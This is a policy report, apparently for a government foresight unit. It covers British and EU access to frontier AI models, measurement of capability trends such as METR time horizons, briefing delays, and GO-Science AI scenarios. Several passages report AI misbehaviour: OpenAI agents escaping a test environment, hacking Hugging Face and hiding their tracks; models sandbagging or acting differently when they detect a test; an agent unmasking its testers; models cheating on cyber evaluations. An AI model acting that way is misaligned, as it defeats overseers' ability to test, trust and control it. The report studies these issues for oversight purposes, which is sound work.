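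The official described an order of testing in which American testers go first, which is milder than a ban. AISI's early test of Astra could fit that policy if American testers had gone first. But if the US review lasts until launch day, AISI can start testing only when everyone else gets access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models, and concern about how little the administration had disclosed about its AI security framework.

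On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Developers were allowed but not obliged to share their models, so AISI again relied on each developer's goodwill. It had also learned that a single request from Washington could interrupt its work.

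This was the second interruption in four months, after the summer's export controls on Anthropic's models. Jones reported that the Commerce Department had worried that users could get round the models' safeguards, and the administration later restored access. Neither episode reflected badly on AISI's testing, so a unit can do good work and still lose access because of a dispute that has little to do with it.

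### The EU's legal powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, including safety test results. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly one that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can demand access to the model through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

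Developers of the largest models also have to report some information without being asked. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies usually plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may receive the notice long before the model is released. These developers must also report serious incidents.

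The scientific panel of outside experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The alert must describe the facts and explain the panel's concerns. The Commission can then decide whether to demand information or test the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer for the panel's own work.

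Companies' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. By December 2026, it had held its powers to compel access and impose fines for only four months. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The law is weakest on models that companies don't release. It largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could dispute the AI Office's right to examine a model that only its own engineers use. A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among those who signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess risks during development and normally to send the AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market.

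Using legal powers also takes capable staff who know which document to ask for and can recognise when an answer is incomplete. The AI Office pays its technical staff less than AISI does.

### What the Commons committee found

On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about their work with AISI, before hearing from AISI and senior officials. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said the officials had admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

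The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report five weeks later. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent. But the MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's.

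The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules, and half of them concern information:

- The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- They don't have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other five concern defining acceptable risk, controlling models during training and internal use, halting deployment, preventing irreversible releases and compensating victims. Better access wouldn't fix these. If AISI found that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer disagreed, the institute could only warn ministers. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

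The MPs also acknowledged that most of the leading models are built by companies based in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. They therefore asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which the UK could pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

### Should the UK have a legal right to access?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government later told MPs that it would consult on such rules and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By October 2026 it had not introduced the legislation. It also had not used its new powers to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which are aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026).

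On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it much more broadly. In Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer might be covered by the law because a British energy company used its model.

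Even if Smith's reading is right, ministers seem reluctant to use such powers for routine testing. On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

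Supporters of a legal right to access can point to September, when AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 despite having good staff, three years of experience and a record of finding flaws. A law would also apply equally to every developer. At present, a company that shares a model risks an embarrassing finding that a competitor can avoid by refusing.

One objection to requiring access by law is that companies would share only what the law required. AISI has tested models without their usual safeguards and examined companies' internal monitoring systems, and it would be hard to write a law that covered every useful form of access. Engineers who now explain a problem on the phone might also refer AISI to their lawyers. A law could set a minimum and leave deeper access to agreement, but some companies would probably give no more than the minimum.

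Companies might also release fewer models in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but the UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules, such as those on data protection, or ordinary business decisions may explain its 7%. At most, the four-point difference between the UK and the EU gives a rough idea of how many more releases stricter AI rules might delay or prevent. Comparing releases in the EU before and after August 2026 would be a better test.

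The companies' location is a more serious problem. Britain could make testing a condition of selling to British customers, which is roughly how the EU regulates American developers. But Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by staying away. The condition also wouldn't apply to a model that a company used only in San Francisco. If the White House had asked Anthropic not to share a model that British law required it to submit, Anthropic would probably have delayed the British launch.

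The remaining dispute is whether AISI should become a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants it to be an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* also wants AISI to be independent, but argues that regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. A tester who also makes the final decision is less free to report an uncertain result.

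Parliament could avoid much of this problem by giving a minister or an existing regulator the power to order access, while AISI runs the tests and reports what it finds. The law could start with a few duties that are easy to check, such as giving notice of a new frontier model, reporting serious incidents and allowing a fixed period for testing before release. This wouldn't solve a dispute with Washington, but it would stop a company from quietly skipping a test for commercial reasons.

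Incident reporting is probably the best place to start, because it is less of a burden on companies than handing over an unreleased model. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. In September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Even the US task force, which aims to prevent overregulation, said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. If Britain required similar reports, companies would find it hard to cite the burden as a reason to leave.

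### What a unit can learn without permission

Open-weight models provide the most dependable access. A unit can download one, remove its safeguards, retrain it and examine its inner workings, and the developer can't take the copy back. Testing it also gives the unit a rough idea of what the best closed models could do some months earlier. AISI estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. But testing open-weight models won't show what the newest closed models can do, and those are the most likely to surprise a minister.

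Officials can buy access to closed models like any other customer. This shows what the public can do with them, which is often what a police force or a hospital needs to know. But the developer can change the model without warning, hide its written reasoning or close an account that sends suspicious requests. A unit should therefore save dated results and repeat important tests regularly.

Officials can learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen by studying its chips and data centres. They can collect planning applications, electricity connections, company accounts and customs records. They can then estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed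 for 90 days, would do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is about 30 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

This method estimates what a company could train, but the company might be using the same chips to serve customers. It also misses improvements in training methods, which can produce a better model from the same number of calculations. The estimate is most useful for deciding which questions to ask the company.

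Employees can supply some of the missing information. A researcher inside a company may know that managers cut a safety test short or that a model has been in internal use for months. The former employees who appeared before the Commons committee gave MPs an account to put to the companies the same day. Whistleblowers usually know only part of what happened, and some have grievances, so a unit should treat their claims as leads to check. It also needs a secure way for whistleblowers to contact it and enough technical knowledge to understand what they report. Few will come forward if they risk a lawsuit or can't find another job, which is why the committee listed the lack of protection for them among its ten gaps.

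The victims of an incident may be easier to approach. Hugging Face, for example, had its own records of the July intrusion and its own reasons to investigate. A unit that keeps in touch with security teams at banks, hospitals and software companies can hear about a misbehaving model even if the developer hasn't noticed.

### Borrowing access from other countries

Australia and Germany have no company building the most capable models. Under their 2026 agreements with the UK, Australia's institute works with AISI on best practice in evaluation and shares research findings, and Germany cooperates on developing advanced AI safely and on understanding and managing its risks.

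These agreements are less ambitious than the one the UK and US institutes signed in April 2024, which covered joint testing, staff exchanges and shared access to models. AISI's summaries of the Australian and German agreements don't mention sharing models. Partners mainly get AISI's knowledge, which can still be valuable. For example, AISI might discover that an unreleased model can break into a common type of water-treatment controller. If its agreement with the developer allowed, AISI could warn Australian officials about the weakness, who could then fix their own controllers without using the model.

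The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national institutes together to agree on how to test models. In July 2025, institutes from several countries ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network met in Seoul a year later to continue its work on best practice. Shared methods let a small institute use another country's results without repeating every test. In return, the small institute can, for example, check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Korean as in English.

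A government that relies on another body's access to models loses its source of information when that body loses access. Australian officials relying on AISI for news of Mythos 5.1 would have learned nothing in September, because AISI didn't have the model either. Germany is better protected because it sits on the AI Act's board of member states, and the AI Office must tell the board what steps it takes after an alert from the scientific panel.

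Secrecy rules also limit what partners can receive. The British government's October proposals for the cyber bill would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Telecompaper. Australia and Germany would qualify, but Japan and South Korea would not. Countries that are left out have good reason to keep a few testers of their own for open-weight models, which they can study regardless of what the British and American governments decide.

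## Measuring capabilities and the delay in government's picture

To show a minister how fast the technology is moving, a unit with access to AI models has to give successive models the same tests. AISI did this with cyber tasks and estimated in 2026 that the length of task a model could complete was doubling about every five months. At that pace, a minister relying on six-month-old results underestimates the best models by a factor of more than two on this measure. Much of the delay comes from writing and clearing briefings and making decisions, which a government can speed up by itself. The strongest models also now pass some of the hardest tests as soon as testers finish building them, a problem the government has less control over.

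### From test scores to a doubling time

A score of 60% on a hacking test means little to a non-specialist, because it depends on how hard the test is. METR, the nonprofit that worked with the 2023 taskforce under its old name, ARC Evals, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

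1. Choose the tasks. METR's are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.
2. Time skilled people on each task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, and averages the successful attempts. If it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. Run the model on every task. METR makes six separate attempts at each.
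4. Fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon". Testers who care more about reliability use 80%.
5. Plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, fit an exponential curve and calculate the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to become twice as large.

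Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and it succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks. Its odds on one-hour tasks are then four to one, an 80% chance of success, so its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If the best model released 15 months later has a 50% horizon of 32 hours, that horizon has doubled three times, or once every five months.

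Ministers could easily misread these numbers. A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. It doesn't mean that the model works unsupervised for four hours (models usually finish much faster than people do), or that it can do half of everything a professional does in four hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

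The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks, and the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. A unit that changes its tests therefore has to run the new ones on older models too, or it may mistake the effect of the new tests for faster progress. This isn't always possible, because developers withdraw old models, but a unit could ask for continued access to a few of them when it negotiates access to new ones.

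### The starting point in December 2025

The UK published its first public overview of AISI's test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report covers more than 30 AI systems, the newest from October 2025. Ministers intended to use the findings to inform policy and guide work with developers, according to a UK government factsheet issued the same day (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

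| Skill | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% success |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
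| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | First model to beat experts (mid-2024) | Almost 90% above experts |
| Simplified versions of tasks an AI would need to copy itself | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% success |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. It treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace could have been faster.

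The biology comparisons are less dramatic than they sound, because the experts scored only 38% and a score 60% higher is about 61%. An experiment with people is more useful for judging the danger. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI's uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9 times shows a clear effect of uncertain size.

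### The faster estimate of 2026

AISI's eight-month figure was soon out of date. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. This estimate used an 80% success rate and allowed models only 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per task. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

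Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of about five months has reasonable support. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that AI's offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But all three estimates use METR's method, so they could share its flaws.

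The long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. AISI's suite had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had few human timings for them. METR had timed people on five of its 31 tasks of that length. AISI later found that raising token limits also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so a fixed limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

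### What a delay costs

If task length doubles every D months, a picture that is L months old understates current task length by a factor of 2^(L/D). The middle column below uses AISI's estimate of D, rounded to five months. The other columns show how much the factor changes with different values of D.

| Age of the picture | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
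|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Suppose a minister is correctly told that the best models can complete four-hour cyber tasks. With a five-month doubling time, the figure would be about nine hours after six months and 21 hours after a year. A minister still relying on the original briefing a year later would think the models could do half a day's work, when they could do more than two days' worth.

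An official can correct for some of this if the briefing gives the date of the tests and the doubling time, which are enough to work out roughly where the trend should be now. The correction fails when a model departs from the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, or when the doubling time is out of date. Someone planning a year ahead with the December 2025 figure would have expected task length to grow by a factor of 2.8, but AISI's internal estimate two months later implied a factor of 5.9.

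The calculation covers only one skill, measured in one way. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous, because the extra length might make no practical difference or might be just enough for the model to complete a whole attack without help. The table can't be applied to biology, where AISI mostly compares models with experts and doesn't measure task length. Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models at intervals, so a three-month-old picture may be almost right until a major release makes it badly wrong.

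### Where the time goes

Information delay is the time between when a capability first exists and when a decision-maker learns of it. Several stages add to this delay, and the decision itself then takes more time.

| Stage | Real examples | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | None for open-weight models; closed models may arrive before release, at launch or later | Standing agreements with developers |
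| Testing | Four days for one model on one cyber test; at least one to two weeks for a METR time horizon | Standing test suites and automated testing |
| Writing and clearance | 18 days for AISI's hardest cyber test; about three months for its 4.7-month estimate | Short notes and clearance rules agreed in advance |
| Briefing | One day from letter to public use by the Prime Minister | A direct route to the decision-maker |
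| Decision | Rarely recorded | Thresholds agreed in advance |

Testing can be quick if the test already exists. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI uses to test models' hacking ability, took five months to build. AISI used it to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December. If AISI had started building the network when the model arrived, the results would have come the following spring.

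Automation shortens testing less than one might expect. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's horizon. In theory these take a day, but in practice the work takes at least one to two weeks, because systems break, tasks need repairs and several people check for cheating. AISI has released free tools for running tests and reviewing the results. It says one stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, and another helps reviewers find the important moments in an agent's work.

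A smaller test can also produce a useful early result. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release on just 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR couldn't establish the model's upper limit, but the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. A minister could use that finding in the first week, while the unit continued with the full set of tests.

The 4.7-month estimate took much longer to reach the public. AISI made it internally in February and published it in May. On 7 September, about seven months after the estimate was made, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that most recent models substantially exceeded the trend. At that five-month doubling rate, task length would grow 2.6 times in seven months.

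AISI could have told ministers in February, so this example doesn't show that they were seven months behind. But a hospital or a bank depends mostly on what the government publishes. Narayan gave a rate of growth rather than a current level, which was sensible because a rate usually goes out of date more slowly.

For routine results, a unit could send a one-page note within two days of finishing the tests and the full technical paper weeks later. The note would give the model, the date, the change since the last model and the main reason to doubt the result. If a result is surprising and rests on a few runs, it makes sense to wait for the paper, but the unit should still tell the minister that it is checking the result.

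A company's clearance process can remove evidence as well as delay findings. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence the testers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence. A government unit should negotiate at least those rights before testing, along with a deadline for the company's objections. Redactions meant to protect trade secrets from competitors shouldn't apply to the version ministers read.

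A leader who is already interested can be briefed almost immediately. AISI's letter to Burnham was dated 29 November, and he quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Decisions are harder to speed up, and the best method is probably to agree on thresholds before the results arrive. OpenAI does this for its own models, rating a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical". Constantin reports that AISI's later results supported OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it.

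A government could write its own version. For instance, it could decide that if any model completes AISI's hardest cyber test without help in half its attempts, the National Cyber Security Centre will warn operators of critical services within three days. Ministers would argue about the rule before any company's launch depended on the outcome. The rule also needs to cover cases where a unit can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, because waiting for proof could use up most of the time the threshold was meant to save.

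### How much warning is left

Governments have roughly as long to prepare for a new cyber capability as open-weight models take to match the best closed models. After that, anyone can use the capability without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that catching up takes four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

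The lower figure comes from short, specific cyber tasks, where GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The government doesn't get all of that time, because the gap starts when a developer releases the closed model and every stage uses up part of it. The table below gives three examples in months. The writing and clearance times in the fast and slow cases are close to AISI's actual times for Zero Energy and the 4.7-month estimate. Most of the other figures are assumptions.

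| Stage | Fast | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access after release | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Testing after release | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing and clearance | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Briefing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **4** | **7** |
| Left from a 4-month gap | 2.5 | 0 | 3 months late |
| Left from a 7-month gap | 5.5 | 3 | 0 |

In the ordinary case, halving the testing time would save about a week, while halving the decision time would save a month. A government would therefore reduce the delay more by settling who can issue a warning than by buying its testers more computing power.

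The people who receive the warning also need time to act on it. If a hospital group takes three months to replace vulnerable software, even the fast government's warning comes too late when the gap is four months. Testing before release helps, and learning about a model while its developer is still using it internally could add several months of warning.

The deadline could be earlier or later. AISI said its tests probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, and that its estimate didn't predict whether they would soon match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some criminals won't wait for open-weight models. By late 2025, AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although doing so for one model took over seven hours of expert work, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

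However, a capable model doesn't immediately make someone a capable attacker, because criminals also need targets and a way to profit. Cost is unlikely to hold them back for long, since AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched. The estimate also covers only cyber tasks, so it can't be used to set a deadline for preparing against biological weapons.

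### Tests that models outgrow

When a model passes every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

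AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to be much harder than its earlier simulated networks, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

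Construction took five months, about one doubling time. If testers design a new test around what models can do when work on it begins, models will on average handle tasks twice as long by the time it is ready. Testers therefore have to aim well beyond what current models can do, which means designing tasks that no existing model can help them check.

Timing human experts on long tasks is expensive. Suppose a unit wanted 20 tasks that each take an expert a month, or 160 hours, and hired three experts to complete each one. That would take 9,600 hours, more than five years of work for one person. The unit could estimate the times instead, but the trend would then depend on guesses for the longest tasks, which matter most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure AI agents'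 true horizons through the end of the year.

A cheaper solution is to keep the type of task but replace its contents. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped partly because the model had seen the older flaws in training and partly because the new ones are harder. Either way, the rebuilt test can again distinguish better models from worse ones.

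Tests with several levels of difficulty also stay useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" ones. A unit could hold back a top level like this from routine testing so that the tasks don't leak into training data.

The same problem affects tests of whether AI can do AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Such tasks often need human markers, so a unit that adopts them will get broader results but wait longer for each one.

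### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models sandbagging without being told to and found no cases, though in a few records a model noticed the test and acted differently.

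That search relied mainly on what the models wrote down while working, so it could miss a model that does not write down all its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar difficulty when it tracks how often its models reason about who will grade or monitor them. It separately counts cases where a model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the result, but it can only count what appears in the written reasoning.

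Test environments can reveal who is running them. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source AI agent in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Cheating can push results in the other direction. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a badly protected file, an automatic marker may credit it with a skill it didn't use. The model's ability to find the file may also be worrying, but that is a separate result, and the unit should tell the minister which of the two it observed. Human review of surprising results is slow, but cutting it to save a few days would be a mistake.

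### From the laboratory to real use

Zero Energy was harder than earlier tests but still easier than many real targets. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main differences: no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards. The result therefore doesn't mean that a customer could use the public version to break into a company, but it does show that the lack of a planted weakness is no longer enough to stop the best models. That is a good reason to watch such networks more closely.

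Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead its index of AI capabilities. Real tasks often involve deciding what matters, which is hard to mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

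Laboratory results do not always exaggerate what models can do in practice. Testers often give a model less computing power and simpler tools than a determined attacker would. AISI raised one model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points with two weeks' work on the software and instructions around it. An attacker can also choose the weakest of a thousand companies, while AISI's models had to break into the one network they were given. In biology, AISI found that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

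A unit can check its test results against real use by running small trials with people. It could give two groups of junior security staff the same target, let only one group use the new model, and compare how far each gets in a week. Such a trial takes longer and costs more than an automated test, so it is best kept for abilities that a minister would act on. For other abilities, the unit can ask the National Cyber Security Centre each month whether the attacks it sees resemble anything in the latest tests.

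## Writing scenarios and forecasts that policy can use

A minister planning a five-year programme needs a view of how AI may develop in that time. The British government has mostly used scenarios for this, while forecasting groups collect probabilities and score them afterwards. A foresight unit does better with both methods than with either alone, though both have fallen short. Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress after 2022, and GO-Science had to rewrite its first AI scenarios within three years.

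### What a trend line leaves out

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the best models can complete tasks that take a person ten hours. If that length keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about four years of full-time work by the end of 2030. If the doubling time lengthens to ten months from the end of 2027, it will reach only about four months. Today's data fit both futures equally well. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) notes that much of the recent progress may have come from rapid growth in computing power, so progress could slow if that growth slows.

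Forecasters also can't tell from a trend in AI's abilities what people will do with them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities grow faster than people put them to use. Driverless cars, for example, have to spread from city to city and satisfy new regulations along the way. A transport minister therefore needs to think about regulators and passengers as well as the models.

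### Building a set of scenarios

GO-Science's method, which it set out in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), has four steps:

1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to predict. GO-Science listed 27 and grouped them into five. Changes that experts expected in almost any future, such as more capable models, went into the background of every scenario.
2. Give each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
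3. Discard the combinations that don't hold together. Officials compare each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary. GO-Science got down to 13 this way, and experts then voted for a final five.
4. Write each one out as a story, with enough detail for officials to test a policy against it.

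The experts voted for the most diverse and informative set, so a likely future could be left out because it resembled another one. The consistency check also depends on judgement. In one of the 2023 scenarios, AI put many people out of work although businesses made only moderate use of it, rated three out of five. GO-Science later raised the rating to five, because job losses on that scale would require so many firms to adopt AI.

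A simpler method is to place scenarios on two axes. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, places its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how few organisations control the best systems. A minister can remember two axes, but these two don't distinguish a future with secure AI from an equally fast one with dangerous AI.

A government also doesn't need access to unreleased models to write scenarios. Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank hosted a workshop on national security scenarios. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the workshop.

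### The 2023 scenarios and what happened next

GO-Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios quickly, for the international AI summit of November 2023. The scenarios cover five uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. The full report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science didn't publish it until April 2025.

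GO-Science left new UK policies out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own and see what changed. It also left out largely favourable futures, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. A research company discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public, who put safety ahead of capability. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits, though the scenarios concentrated on risks.

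Each scenario is set in 2030, so it is too early to judge how accurate they are. But GO-Science also listed turning points in 2025 that would lead to each one, and readers can compare those with what happened.

| 2023 scenario | The world in 2030 | Turning point in 2025 | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source agents cause accidents and help attackers | Conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers find cheaper methods | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, but the largest companies also kept building |
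| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised systems replace workers, causing a public backlash | Data-centre shortages push developers towards specialised systems | General-purpose models remained at the frontier |
| AI "Wild West" | Many developers compete, and crime using AI is widespread | Authoritarian states sell cheap AI worldwide, and criminals get tailored phishing tools | China took the lead in open-weight models, and British officials reported a surge in AI-assisted attacks |
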